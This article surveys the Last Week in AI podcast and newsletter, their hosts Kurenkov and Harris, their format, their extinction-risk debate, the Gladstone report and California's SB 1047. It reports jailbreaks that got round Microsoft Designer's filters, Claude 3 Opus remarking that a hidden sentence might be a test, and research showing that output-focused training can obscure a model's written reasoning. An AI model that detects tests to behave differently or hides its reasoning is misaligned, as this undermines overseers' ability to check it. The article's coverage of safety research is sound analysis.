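# Last Week in AI, 2023 to 2025: Andrey Kurenkov and Jeremie Harris on AI news after ChatGPT

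## The newsletter, the podcast and the two hosts

Last Week in AI is a digest of news about artificial intelligence, published as a newsletter on Substack and as a podcast. Andrey Kurenkov, who trained as an AI researcher at Stanford, runs both. Since 2023 his regular co-host on the podcast has been Jeremie Harris, a former physicist and a co-founder of Gladstone AI, a firm that works on AI safety and national security. They began covering the news together soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and continued as AI became a subject for legislatures and trade officials as well as engineers.

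The newsletter and the podcast are numbered separately. For example, newsletter #339 and podcast #238 both cover the middle of March 2026.

### From Skynet Today to a weekly show

Both outlets grew out of Skynet Today, which Kurenkov founded so that people who know AI could write about it for a wider public. Last Week in AI's Substack page still describes this as "accessible and informed coverage" of AI. The podcast was first called Let's Talk AI, and that name is still in the URL of an old directory entry for Last Week in AI.

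In 2020 Kurenkov co-hosted Last Week in AI with Sharon Zhou, also of the Stanford AI Lab. That year, short "mini episodes" rounded up the news (the fifth came out on 21 June 2020), and longer ones covered subjects such as AI and the coronavirus. Kurenkov also interviewed researchers, including Tim Hwang of Georgetown University on competition between countries over AI.

Harris first appeared as a guest, in joint episodes with Towards Data Science, another podcast he was hosting. The first was in 2021, and the second, on 6 January 2022, looked back at the year. About six minutes of the second episode covered *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, a research paper which argues that highly capable agents will tend to look for positions that leave them many options, and will therefore tend to seek power. According to the episode notes, alignment, the work of getting an AI system to reliably do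 what its developers or users intend, should be a priority. Harris or a colleague probably wrote the notes, since they refer to a Towards Data Science interview that "we" did.

The podcast then stopped for four months. It returned on 5 February 2023 with Last Week in AI's *#110* (2023), titled "We're back! ChatGPT, ChatGPT, ChatGPT, and some other stuff". According to the notes, it would follow a regular weekly schedule "with a new co-host", who is not named. The co-host was probably Harris, but the first firm date for him is 23 April 2023, when Last Week in AI released #119 with notes advertising "Jeremie's new book", *Quantum Physics Made Me Do It*. The book is about physics and human self-understanding, with some thoughts on what they mean for AI and sentience.

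### Who the hosts are

In episode #153 of Last Week in AI, released on 4 February 2024, Kurenkov said that he had finished a PhD focused on AI the year before and now worked at a generative AI startup. Harris described Gladstone, where he worked, as an AI safety company dealing with national security, export controls, alignment and weaponization. He said the work led him and his colleagues to think of AI as potentially "WMD like or WMD enabling". A few months later, in episode #174, he called Gladstone an "AI national security company". By then the company had published its government-commissioned report on AI risk.

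Both hosts work in the field they cover. Kurenkov's startup, Astrocade, offers a tool for making games with AI agents. Its launch was the first story in episode #219, in August 2025, and the show invited listeners in the notes to sign up as Astrocade ambassadors. One of the show's two contact addresses is a mailbox at Harris's firm, Gladstone. When Harris talks about chip exports or safety legislation, he is talking about his own line of business. That probably makes him better informed than most commentators on these subjects, and it also gives him a stake in whether governments take them seriously.

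### The running order

The format took a few months to settle. The notes to #110 have only four main headings, the last of them "Art & Fun Stuff", and #120, at the end of April 2023, ran as a single long list. Then, in the listings that Last Week in AI posted from #121 (7 May 2023) onwards, six blocks appear in an order that hardly changed for years:

- Tools & Apps
- Applications & Business
- Projects & Open Source
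- Research & Advancements
- Policy & Safety
- Synthetic Media & Art (the hosts dropped "Fun Stuff" within weeks)

New frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, usually come up in the first block. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters (the "weights") anyone can download and run, usually appear in the third. That block's title is a bit loose, because a company can release weights without releasing everything that "open source" normally implies. The hosts knew about the dispute over the term. In August 2023, Last Week in AI #132 listed an item headlined "Llama and ChatGPT Are Not Open-Source". Llama is Meta's family of downloadable models.

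Many episodes open with listener comments and corrections. In most segments, the hosts discuss one or two stories at some length, then quickly cover several more in a "lightning round". Episodes from the spring and summer of 2023 ran from about 70 minutes to nearly two hours. Later episodes vary more in length, from 47 minutes for #221 to 2 hours 39 minutes for *#195* (2025).

Policy comes late in the running order, so listeners who stop early may miss the hosts' views on it. Last Week in AI's timestamps for #153, which runs an hour and three quarters, show Policy & Safety starting at 1:22:45, after a good deal of discussion about chatbots and funding rounds.

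### How weekly, and with whom

The podcast came out close to weekly, with some missed weeks. In the 47 weeks after #113 (4 March 2023), 39 episodes came out, ending with #152 (28 January 2024). The next 43, up to #195 (5 January 2025), took 49 weeks. The pace then dropped to 34 episodes in 51 weeks, ending with #229, which the hosts recorded on 19 December 2025 and released on Christmas Day.

Most of the 2025 slowdown came between #219 on 11 August and #227 on 9 December, when the average gap between episodes rose from about nine days to fifteen. Harris was away for nearly all of that time, until #227, whose title begins "Jeremie is back!" Kurenkov recorded #220 to #226 with guests Daniel Bashir, Michelle Lee, Jon Krohn and Gavin Purcell. (The podcast feed lists Lee as co-host of #223, but the Substack post by Last Week in AI (2025) lists Erik Schnultz.) The co-hosts' opinions about AI in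 those seven episodes, from late August to late November 2025, are therefore not Harris's.

Guests had filled in before, including Krohn, who hosts the Super Data Science podcast, on episode #130 in July 2023. On #217 two years later, he thanked both regular hosts for having him back. Purcell, of the podcast AI for Humans, replaced Harris on #168 in 2024 and again on #185, which covered California's vetoed AI bill.

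The episode numbering contains errors (#119 appears as the 118th episode in its own notes, and one feed has two episodes labelled #235), so it is safest to cite an episode by both number and date. Episodes can also come out well after they were recorded, so the recording date is the one to use when judging what the hosts could have known. Kurenkov and Harris recorded #238 on 18 March 2026, but it reached podcast apps on 26 March and Substack on 1 April, with an apology from Kurenkov for the delay.

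### One story on air: the Taylor Swift deepfakes

Episode #153 gives a good idea of how the two work together. Kurenkov moved the synthetic media block to the front of the show to open with the story of the week, a set of sexually explicit AI-generated images of the singer Taylor Swift. The published transcript has no speaker labels, but the hosts alternate, and the hand-overs make it fairly clear who is talking.

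Kurenkov reported that one post on the social network X drew 45 million views before X suspended the account, and that X restricted searches for Swift's name for a time. Reporters had traced many of the images to Microsoft Designer, an image tool whose filters should have blocked them.

Harris turned almost at once from Swift to jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to do what its developer has tried to forbid. He saw the incident as another case of society failing to come to terms with them. Companies spend tens of millions of dollars on safeguards, he said, but workarounds always exist. Finding one may take a while, but it then spreads "at the speed of software". The top post had stayed up for 17 hours. Harris asked whether the toolmaker, the platform or the people who shared the images were responsible, and left the question open.

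The story came up again a few minutes later under Tools & Apps, because Microsoft had added protections to Designer. Harris argued that however big a team Microsoft puts on this, nobody knows how to solve alignment, meaning how to get AI systems to "reliably do what we want them to do". He said this could lead to catastrophe in the long term, and that it already leaves companies unable to prevent jailbreaks or predict how their models will behave across a wide range of prompts. He thought guardrails help up to a limit, and that raising it would take basic breakthroughs in the science of understanding AI. Kurenkov agreed, used the article to explain how users had got round the filter, and concluded more modestly that anyone selling an AI product has to be really careful about this sort of thing.

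Harris moves quickly from a leaky filter to the conclusion that the science of alignment is unsolved. Designer did what its users wanted and not what Microsoft wanted, so this was a failure of alignment only if the developer's intentions are what matter. People who worry about catastrophe mostly have in mind a system that acts against everybody's wishes, and a filter that misses indirect wording is a more ordinary fault. His narrower point, that patches would not end jailbreaks, has held up better. The running order of #226 in November 2025 included a paper on a new "universal" jailbreak, and #231 in January 2026 had one on defences against jailbreaks.

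The same event came up a third time more than 80 minutes into the episode, when the hosts spent about five minutes on a US bill, prompted by the images, against nonconsensual sexual deepfakes. The fixed running order splits up big stories and spreads the hosts' view of them over an hour or more of audio.

### The same week in print

In March 2026, Last Week in AI covered two of the same stories in newsletter #339 (23 March) and podcast #238, within a few days of each other. One was DLSS 5, Nvidia's software for making video games look more realistic with generative AI. The other was OpenAI's decision to focus on business and productivity products.

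The newsletter summarizes press reports on DLSS 5 in three paragraphs, covering what the software does, which games will support it, what it did to some characters' faces in early demonstrations, and why some developers disliked the result. Three sentences of opinion follow under the label "Editor's Take". The editor thought the hostile reaction was "a shame" given the technical achievement, blamed Nvidia for not putting artists' control of the software "front and center", and looked forward to seeing it in practice. The newsletter summarizes the OpenAI story in the same way, reporting that Anthropic's share of business spending on AI had risen to 40%, while OpenAI's had fallen from about half to about 27%.

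The podcast's two hours go mostly to covering a wide range of items, 22 in all, and to technical work. By its timestamps, the hosts discussed DLSS 5 for less than two and a half minutes, hardly longer than it takes to read the newsletter's version, and OpenAI's change of course for nearly eight. The Policy & Safety block ran for 33 minutes, and seven of its eight items were safety research or tests of models, such as whether a model's written-out reasoning reflects its actual beliefs or how well AI agents carry out multi-step cyberattacks. The eighth was about a licence for Nvidia chips.

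In the newsletter, the label separates reporting from opinion. On the podcast, the hosts mix the two, sometimes within a sentence, and their opinions are longer and less guarded. They express most of their views on extinction risk and export policy there.

### Where both stand in 2026

The newsletter began 2026 at roughly its old pace. According to its archive, nine issues followed #330 in the thirteen weeks between 25 December 2025 and 23 March 2026. The next nine took almost 35 weeks. Issue #340 came out on 5 May, after a six-week gap, and #341 followed three weeks later. Issue #347, on 11 November, was titled "Last Week (Month) in AI" and covered five weeks of news. Issue #348 came out ten days later.

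The podcast continued during the newsletter's six-week gap in spring, releasing six episodes, #238 to #243, according to the directory CastFox. Three of those, #239 to #241, are missing from the Substack archive of Last Week in AI, so anyone who followed the show only there would have thought it had stopped too. From Christmas 2025 to early September 2026, episodes came out every nine to ten days on average, slightly more often than in 2025.

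Kurenkov and Harris were still the hosts when they recorded #256 on 3 September 2026. According to the episode notes (Last Week in AI, 2026), OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra just after the recording, so the hosts left it for the next episode.

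## New models and the debate on extinction risk

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, five weeks after the podcast returned from its break. Six days later, the Last Week in AI newsletter led with it, describing GPT-4 in the headline as "much better than ChatGPT". The newsletter highlighted that one version could take in 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time, and that the model was multimodal, accepting images as well as text.

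Jon Krohn, the occasional guest host, made three episodes about GPT-4 for his own show: one introducing the model, one covering its commercial uses, and one discussing its risks with Harris. He recalled them in SuperDataScience's *AGI Could Be Near* (2024), a long interview with Kurenkov that is the fullest account of how the two regular hosts differed over human-level AI. GPT-4 convinced Krohn that human-level AI might not be decades away, and Kurenkov came to the same view a year later.

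### The August 2023 special

Extinction risk, the chance that AI leads to the death of all humans, came up repeatedly on the podcast that summer. According to the episode listings (Last Week in AI, 2023), #130 (24 July) included ten minutes on an article titled "What are the chances of an AI apocalypse?" A week later, #131 included seven and a half minutes on another, "The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk". On 29 August Kurenkov and Harris released a special episode on the subject, two and a quarter hours long, with no news coverage.

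Last Week in AI's *AI and Existential Risk* (2023) spends the most time on definitions, about 25 minutes according to its outline. Definitions matter because "x-risk", short for existential risk, can include permanent catastrophes that leave people alive, such as a dictatorship that nobody can ever overthrow. Someone who puts x-risk at 10% might put extinction much lower, and two people can argue without noticing that they mean different things.

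The hosts then spent five and a half minutes on risk scenarios and nearly twelve on "pathways to extinction". Separating the two makes sense, because losing control of an AI system doesn't by itself explain how everyone would die. Their broad reading list of eight works included *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI*, *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* and *AI x-risk, approximately ordered by embarrassment*.

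Kurenkov and Harris spent nine and a half minutes setting out their own positions and another 23 debating them. The outline has only headings for this part, so their remarks from the following year are a better guide to what each believed.

Two later exchanges were about x-risk within five years (nine minutes) and whether people could control an AGI (eight and a half). AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which Kurenkov uses to mean human-level AI. The two questions are linked. For AI to cause extinction by August 2028, three things have to happen:

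1. Somebody builds AI capable of it.
2. People fail to control that AI, or somebody uses it to kill on purpose.
3. Everyone dies as a result, before the deadline.

The risk of extinction is the product of these probabilities, if each one assumes that the earlier steps have happened. Someone who gives each of the three steps a 50% chance gets 12.5%. Someone who gives a 50% chance to capable AI, 20% to a failure of control or deliberate use, and 10% to the death of everyone gets 1%.

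In August 2023 Kurenkov probably had strong doubts about whether anyone would build such AI in time. He told Krohn in mid-2024 that a year or two earlier he had found it hard to say whether human-level AI would come anytime soon, and the later end of that range is only weeks before the special. Harris's best-documented worry is about the second step, control. He said on #153 that nobody knows how to solve alignment.

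### Outer and inner alignment

Near the end of the special, the hosts discussed outer and inner alignment for four and a half minutes. The terms refer to two places where an attempt to align a system can go wrong.

Outer alignment is whether the goal developers train a system on matches what they want. Suppose a company wants a news app that keeps people well informed, but trains it to get as many clicks as possible. The app learns to recommend stories that make people angry, because those get more clicks. The training worked, but the company picked the wrong goal.

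Inner alignment is about whether a trained system pursues the goal it was trained on. Suppose developers train an AI player to collect a coin in a video game, and the coin is at the far right of every training level. The player may learn to run right rather than to collect the coin. It gets a perfect score until somebody moves the coin, and then it runs past it.

The news company can fix its app by choosing a better measure of success. In the game, the measure was fine, and the fault would not have shown up in any score from the training levels. Inner misalignment is therefore harder to catch, and good behaviour in testing is reassuring only if the tests resemble the situations that matter.

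### Claude 3

By March 2024 several companies were close to matching GPT-4. Anthropic released Claude 3 early that month, and the podcast opened episode #158 with it. According to the show's timestamps, the hosts spent fifteen minutes on it, more than on any other story that week.

The model came in three sizes, Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. According to Guo (2024) in the newsletter *Artificial Ignorance*, prices ranged from below those of OpenAI's older GPT-3.5 to above those of GPT-4, and all three sizes could take in 200,000 tokens. Opus, the largest, beat GPT-4 on various benchmarks. Notre Dame's *Your AI Update* (2024) reported that Anthropic counted ten major ones, and described the earlier Claude models as notably worse than GPT-4. By 31 March the podcast had released the episode *Claude 3 beats GPT-4, Stability CEO resigns, DBRX, TacticAI* (Last Week in AI, 2024).

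Kurenkov hosted episode #159 of Last Week in AI, *Inflection-2.5, Devin, OpenAI board update, SIMA, EU AI Act passed* (2024), with Daniel Bashir while Harris was away. Anthropic had just released Haiku, and Kurenkov highlighted its speed and price. He expected it to power many small applications that need answers in near real time. He also covered Inflection-2.5, whose developer said it approached GPT-4's performance with 40% of the training computation. He described a steady stream of new competitors to GPT-4, which continued after the episode. In one August 2025 episode, the hosts discussed new models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

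Kurenkov was more cautious about Devin, a programming agent from the startup Cognition Labs. Devin resolved 13.8% of the problems in SWE-bench, a test made from real software issues, while earlier systems had resolved a couple of percent. He called it impressive and a step towards automating the job, but "still pretty far" from replacing what most software engineers do. He said that engineers do much more than fix isolated issues, and that nobody had yet shown Devin working in very large codebases. Bashir thought it a little irresponsible to tell engineers that they would have no job in five years.

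ThursdAI, another weekly podcast, passed on an Anthropic prompt engineer's story about the newly released Claude 3 Opus. In a "needle in a haystack" test, testers hide one sentence in a long text and then ask the model about it. Opus found the sentence and wrote that somebody might have put it there as a test. If models can detect tests, their good behaviour in them is weaker evidence of how they will behave elsewhere, though this one response does not show that Opus behaved differently when it detected a possible test.

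### How Kurenkov changed his mind

SuperDataScience calls Kurenkov a former "AGI skeptic" in its episode description. This slightly overstates his scepticism just before his views changed. He told Krohn that he had thought human-level AI could come soon or could take decades, and that he had not considered it definitely likely. He was certainly sceptical of AI coverage, and started Skynet Today partly out of annoyance at sensational claims, such as that AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, was a sign of AGI.

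By the time he recorded the interview with Krohn, during San Francisco's Pride celebrations, he could "easily see it happening in two or three years". The interview was released on 9 July 2024. He said he had changed his mind "just a couple months ago", which would be about April, shortly after he had called Devin far from replacing engineers. The question appeared in the title of a June episode of Last Week in AI, *new Sora rival, OpenAI robotics, understanding GPT4, AGI by 2027?* (2024).

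His argument went roughly like this:

1. A year earlier he had technical reasons for doubt, including limits on how much text a model could handle and remember.
2. Those limits had since receded. ChatGPT had started with room for about 4,000 tokens, and newer models had room for 250,000 to a million.
3. Human-level AI would still need other things, such as the ability to work independently for a while, and vision, audio and ideally movement. Developers were making rapid progress on some of these.
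4. Far more money and talent was going into the remaining problems than before.
5. So progress was unlikely to stop soon, and human-level AI could be two or three years away.

The weak point is the assumption that the remaining obstacles would fall because earlier ones had. A model that can read ten novels at once can't necessarily plan a week's work. Kurenkov raised a related objection himself. Exponential growth can level off, as it did in air travel, and the best models of mid-2024 were all still at about GPT-4's level, with no sign of GPT-5. He said that nobody knew whether progress was flattening, but he had changed his mind because he no longer thought it likely.

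### Where the hosts disagreed about extinction

The switch unsettled him. He told Krohn that it was almost like living with the knowledge that a meteor was coming. But he remained broadly optimistic about the result, while Harris was, in Krohn's words, "really concerned". (Krohn thought that Harris was generally optimistic too. He is a friend of Harris and had advertised on the podcast, so his account of both hosts is a friendly one.)

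As Krohn summarized it, Harris argues that AI has some chance, perhaps 10% and perhaps only 1%, of wiping out all or a large part of humanity, and that a loss that large deserves attention even if it is improbable. He concludes that society should devote resources to preventing it. A 1% chance of losing eight billion people is an expected loss of 80 million, which supports his case. The argument also needs the premise that those resources would reduce the risk, which Krohn left out.

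Kurenkov accepted the conclusion, saying of those working to avert disaster that "we do need those people", though he did not quite share their level of concern. The two hosts therefore largely agreed on whether to fund safety work. The probability of disaster matters much more for costly measures such as licensing AI developers or limiting computing power, which Harris's firm had recommended to the US government that spring.

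Kurenkov drew on history to argue for optimism. The industrial revolution put people out of work and was hard to live through, but it improved life in the long run, and so did computers, the internet and phones. People had also feared that nuclear weapons would end the world, and so far they have not.

The older technologies are weak evidence, since a steam engine could never have killed everyone. Nuclear weapons are a better comparison, but they support Harris's case at least as much, because governments worked hard for decades to avoid a nuclear war. Krohn noted that if people spend heavily on preventing a disaster and none happens, the worriers can still say they were right. Kurenkov also said that hoping for something short of a full dystopia was important for keeping one's sanity, which is sensible advice but has no bearing on the odds of disaster.

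Kurenkov also gave the interview's only specific figure for Harris's fears. He mentioned Harris as one of the intelligent, reasonable people who believe, for instance, that AI has a 20% chance of killing half of humanity within three years. This is a second-hand remark, and he may have meant it only as an example of what such people believe. Killing half of humanity would also fall short of extinction. Neither this remark nor Krohn's summary, which refers to a "large portion" of humanity, gives Harris's probability of extinction.

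The disagreement had shifted between the special and the interview. In 2023 Kurenkov doubted that AI would be capable enough within five years. A year later he had largely dropped that objection but was still much less worried than Harris, so what still divided them must have been control, misuse or how bad the results would be. They may also have pictured different dangers. When Kurenkov discussed preventing disaster, he spoke of stopping misuse, such as people using AI to make nuclear weapons. Harris worried about weapons too, but on #153 he had argued that unsolved alignment could itself lead to catastrophe.

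### GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, thirteen months after Kurenkov had asked whether progress was flattening. He and Harris recorded episode #219 on 8 August and spent almost 14 minutes on the model, longer than on anything else in the episode. The show notes from Last Week in AI (2025) describe GPT-5 as combining all of OpenAI's previous versions into one model, with "notable improvements".

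According to *GPT 5, Opus 4.1, OpenAI's Open Source, Astrocade*, a digest on the podcast directory Castbox, the hosts discussed GPT-5's better reliability, its larger context window (the amount of text a model can take in), a change in safety training, and OpenAI's decision to retire its other models. The digest does not say which host made which point. The newsletter Data Points, in *OpenAI’s long-awaited GPT-5 has arrived*, also stressed GPT-5's competitive pricing and its automatic switching between quick answers and slower reasoning.

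Much of this was about making a better product, and it did not settle whether progress was flattening. #219 also covered a more relevant test, in which the evaluation group METR measured the "time horizon" of Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can reliably complete. It is a measure of independent work, one of the things Kurenkov had said human-level AI would need.

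Safety training shifted its focus to the model's output. A developer can train a model to sort requests into ones to answer and ones to refuse, or can judge whether the answer itself is safe. Judging the answer helps because a request can look harmless but lead to a dangerous reply, or look alarming but have a harmless answer.

Later in the episode the hosts discussed *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, a research note whose finding complicates any training of this kind. CoT is the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Training that rewards only the final answer can also change the written reasoning, so a developer who reads that reasoning for signs of trouble may find it less informative after training. This is close to the problem of inner alignment, because the answers can look right while the reasons behind them become harder to check.

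### The forecasts in late 2026

Kurenkov's "two or three years" falls between the middle of 2026 and the middle of 2027. In the show notes for #256, recorded in September 2026, Last Week in AI reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 were better at agentic work, meaning tasks that a model carries out over many steps by itself. It also reported big gains in biology, including designs for proteins that bind to a chosen target, which laboratory tests verified. OpenAI's Astra, it reported, had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold because it could find and exploit zero-days, flaws in real software that its makers do not know about. Two and a half years earlier, the most impressive programming agent Kurenkov had seen could resolve about one software issue in seven.

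His 2024 guess looks about right for work done on a computer, and much better than his earlier view that human-level AI might take decades. Whether the models count as human-level in general depends partly on physical skills, and he had listed movement as something they would "ideally" have. His remark about Devin has also held up, since it described what one agent could do in March 2024. Bashir's five years run until 2029.

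An attacker could also use Astra's hacking ability for the kind of misuse Kurenkov had in mind. Anthropic judged that its models were still below its risk threshold in biology. These are facts about capability, the first of the three steps to extinction. They do not show how likely people are to lose control, or that losing control would kill everyone.

The five years that the hosts discussed in the special end in August 2028. The three years in the remark about Harris end in mid-2027, and even if they pass safely, that will be only weak evidence about who was right. Suppose one person had put the chance of catastrophe at 20% and another at 1%. A safe outcome was 80% likely on the first estimate and 99% likely on the second, so it favours the second by only about 1.24 to 1. A listener who started out undecided between them should end up about 55% confident in the more optimistic one.

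## 2024: the Gladstone report and California's SB 1047

In March 2024 Gladstone AI published a plan for the US government to reduce catastrophic risks from AI. Harris wrote it with Mark Beall, a colleague at the firm, and his brother Edouard, who was the lead author. That summer California's legislature debated and passed SB 1047, a bill to impose safety duties on developers of the largest models. The podcast covered both the plan and the bill, so Harris was commenting on his own work when he discussed the plan.

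### What the Gladstone report proposed

The State Department commissioned the report, which cost $250,000 according to Krietzberg's *Expert on government-commissioned AI threat report*. Work began in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, VentureBeat reported in *Action plan long in the making provides policy guidelines*. The authors spent thirteen months on it and consulted more than 200 people in governments, cloud companies, safety organizations and AI labs.

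The State Department did not endorse any of *Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024). The report has a disclaimer on its first page saying that the authors are responsible for the contents and that their views are not those of the department or the government. The press accurately called the report "government-commissioned", but readers could easily mistake this for "government-approved".

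The Gladstone report describes the risks of weaponization, in which people use advanced AI for mass harm, and loss of control, in which a system becomes so capable that nobody can contain it. It argues that competition makes both risks worse because labs racing to build AGI spend too little on security and safety. Poor security could let an adversary steal a model and turn it against the United States, and too little safety work could lead a lab to lose control of its own system. The report cites *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, which the podcast had covered in January 2022 when Harris was a guest.

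They proposed five "lines of effort":

1. Within one to three years, the executive branch sets up interim safeguards, including an observatory to follow the field, mandatory safety rules for developers and controls on the AI supply chain.
2. Government agencies train staff, agree on warning signs and write contingency plans for AI incidents.
3. The government pays for research on safety and alignment, and develops standards.
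4. Congress creates a regulator, the Frontier AI Systems Administration, with the power to license AI development and deployment. It also sets criminal and civil liability, and defines emergency powers for fast-moving incidents.
5. The United States works for international law on AI safety, an agency to check that countries comply, and joint supply-chain controls with its allies.

The Gladstone report's most contentious proposal was that Congress make it illegal to train a model with more than a certain amount of computing power, according to Time magazine, which broke the story. The new agency would set the limit. The report also recommended that the authorities urgently consider a ban on publishing the weights of powerful models, which would have made it illegal to release open-weight frontier models in the United States.

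A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a legal duty or limit applies. It is attractive because, before training starts, a developer knows roughly how much computation it will use, but nobody knows what the model will be able to do. Harris and colleagues discussed such limits in terms of an "AI breakout timeline", the time someone would need to match the current best model by training one from scratch. Their example regime aims to make matching GPT-4 take 18 months under worst-case assumptions.

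The breakout time is the computation needed divided by the speed of the available chips. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, and 18 months is about 4.7 × 10⁷ seconds, so the speed limit is roughly 4 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. If one good chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, that is about 1,000 chips. Many companies had more than that in 2024, so regulators who took the example literally would have had to supervise far more than a few frontier labs. The limit also has to fall as training methods improve. If a new method halves the computation needed, an 18-month breakout time allows only about 500 chips.

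### The critics and Harris's answers

David Bader, who directs the Institute for Data Science at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, told Krietzberg that there was "a lot of hype" but also "a lot of real-world threats". He liked the proposals on the supply chain and lab security. He doubted that governments could control AI even with new laws, thought AGI was a long way off, and warned against neglecting other harms, such as biased algorithms and deepfakes.

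This is a reasonable combination of views. Someone who doesn't expect AGI can still want labs to protect their models from thieves, because a model only has to be good at cyberattacks to be worth stealing. A legal limit on training is harder to justify if you don't expect AGI.

Other critics objected to the evidence. The Gladstone report conceded that there was no direct empirical evidence that a future AGI would behave either dangerously or safely. It relied on theory and on experiments with weaker systems, which is hard to avoid with a technology that doesn't exist yet. Its risk estimates are easier to fault. Gladstone had asked technical sources for the chance that AI would lead to "global and irreversible effects", and got answers from 4% to 20%. One of the Harris brothers (Krietzberg gives only the surname) later wrote on X that they had asked just "5-10" people, and that those working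 on the most advanced systems gave the higher numbers. Those people may know more, or people who already expect AI to be very powerful may be more likely to take such jobs. Answers from so small a group can show that some insiders are worried, but not how likely a disaster is.

In *On the Gladstone Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2024) mostly agreed with the report's picture and conclusions, but he had already agreed before reading it, and he thought it failed to convince informed sceptics.

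Harris answered some of this in GZERO's *Avoiding extinction*, an interview about the report. He said the firm had sought interviewees from every main group of informed opinion, including people sceptical of AI risk, and had held workshops where government experts on weapons of mass destruction looked for faults in the analysis and recommendations. This is a decent answer to the suspicion that Gladstone only talked to people who believed in AI risk, but it doesn't justify the probabilities.

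He also told GZERO that the question was how to introduce "common-sense safeguards", not how to stop AI development. In the report, he and his co-authors had called some of their measures "unprecedented", which describes a licensing agency backed by criminal law more accurately. He said that a growing body of data pointed to possible effects on the scale of weapons of mass destruction. That may be fair for weaponization, but it is stronger than what the report claims about loss of control.

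He said that many executives and staff at the labs wanted more balance between capabilities and safety, but competition pushed them to build faster. If so, regulation could help them get that balance, since a lab that slows down alone falls behind. SB 1047 tested this idea within months. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, while Anthropic asked for changes and then gave it cautious support.

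### "Jeremie's Action Plan"

Gladstone released the report to the public on 11 March. Harris missed episode #159, and the podcast discussed the report on #160, released on 24 March. The full title of Last Week in AI's *Nvidia's new GPU, Microsoft pays for Inflection AI, Grok-1 open sourced* (2024) ends with "Jeremie's Action Plan", which disclosed Harris's interest in the report. He had also been open about his employer on earlier episodes. In Last Week in AI's transcript of #156, he mentions that he had been telling listeners Gladstone was hiring.

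According to the timestamps, the hosts spent five and a half minutes on the report, slightly less than on the previous item, a benchmark for dangerous knowledge in AI models. The show did not become an advertisement for Gladstone. But disclosure does not replace an independent reviewer, and five and a half minutes is little time to cover a report of nearly 300 pages and the objections to it.

Harris's stake was less visible when the podcast discussed SB 1047. Gladstone had no formal part in the bill, but Harris had just recommended much stricter rules for the same companies. He didn't mention this in the segment on the bill's passage.

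### How SB 1047 worked

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote the bill. He told Lawfare that he published an outline in September 2023 to get comments from companies, investors, academics and activists, and that Anthropic and GitHub were among those who engaged in good faith.

In its final form, the bill applied to a model if training it took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. Probably no model on the market in 2024 met both conditions. The bill also applied to a modified version of such a model if the additional training took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million.

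Whether the bill covered a model depended on the price of computing as well as the amount used. A chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second needs about 69 million hours to perform 10²⁶ operations. At $2 an hour that costs $139 million, so the bill would have applied, but at $1.40 the same model costs $97 million and would have been exempt. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the computing threshold, but not the $100 million condition. Startups liked that condition because it exempted them, but as computing got cheaper it would gradually have exempted dangerous models too.

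Rozenshtein, Frazier and colleagues (2024) went through the bill on the Lawfare podcast after the veto. A developer had three main sets of duties:

- Before training, it had to protect the model against theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol.
- Before release, it had to test whether the model could cause "critical harm", take reasonable care to prevent that, and hold the model back if the risk was unreasonable.
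- Later, it had to hire outside auditors every year and report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. It could not punish whistleblowers.

Critical harm included mass casualties from a biological weapon and at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Only the state's attorney general could sue over the safety duties. Penalties went up to 10% of the cost of the training computation for a first violation and 30% for later ones. For a model that barely met the cost condition, those maximums would be about $10 million and $30 million.

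Unlike Gladstone's plan, SB 1047 did not require developers to get a licence. They would have written their own safety protocols and decided whether to release a model, though the state could have sued them.

### Li's objection and the August amendments

The podcast followed the bill closely. According to its episode listings, the hosts spent five minutes of episode #172, at the start of July, on the startup investor Y Combinator's campaign against the bill. In #178, released on 16 August, they spent nearly ten minutes on an article by Fei-Fei Li, the Stanford computer scientist often called "the godmother of AI".

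Li considered the bill well-meaning but harmful. According to The Deep View, she argued that it would hold developers liable when others misused their models, and that its "kill switch" would stifle open-source work and research. The Deep View also noted that Li had recently founded a startup worth $1 billion, with money from a16z, an investment firm that opposed the bill.

She was partly right about liability. A developer's duty of care did extend to what others might do with its model, but only for critical harms and only if the developer had been careless. Her objection to the kill switch was weaker, because the shutdown duty covered only copies under the developer's control. Meta would not have had to shut down copies of Llama on other people's computers. Open-weight developers still had a problem, because they can't withdraw or repair a model that people have already downloaded, so they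 have to take all their precautions before release.

In mid-August, after Li's article, Wiener accepted several changes that Anthropic had asked for, along with some of his own:

| | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | Developers give "reasonable assurance" against critical harm | Developers take "reasonable care" to prevent it |
| False statements to the state | Perjury, a crime | No perjury penalty |
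| Penalties | Possible for poor safety practices alone | Only after harm or with an imminent threat |
| Oversight | A new Frontier Model Division | A board inside an existing agency |
| Modified models | A computing threshold decides who is responsible | The modifier must also have spent over $10 million |

The change to penalties probably mattered most. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knows which safety practices work, so the state should punish bad results rather than dictate methods. That works well for common accidents, because companies learn from the first few, but less well for a catastrophe that may happen only once. The attorney general could still ask a court to stop something dangerous, but would have to spot it in time.

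The $10 million rule helped small companies that build on other people's models because it left responsibility with the original developer. Li had complained about original developers bearing that responsibility.

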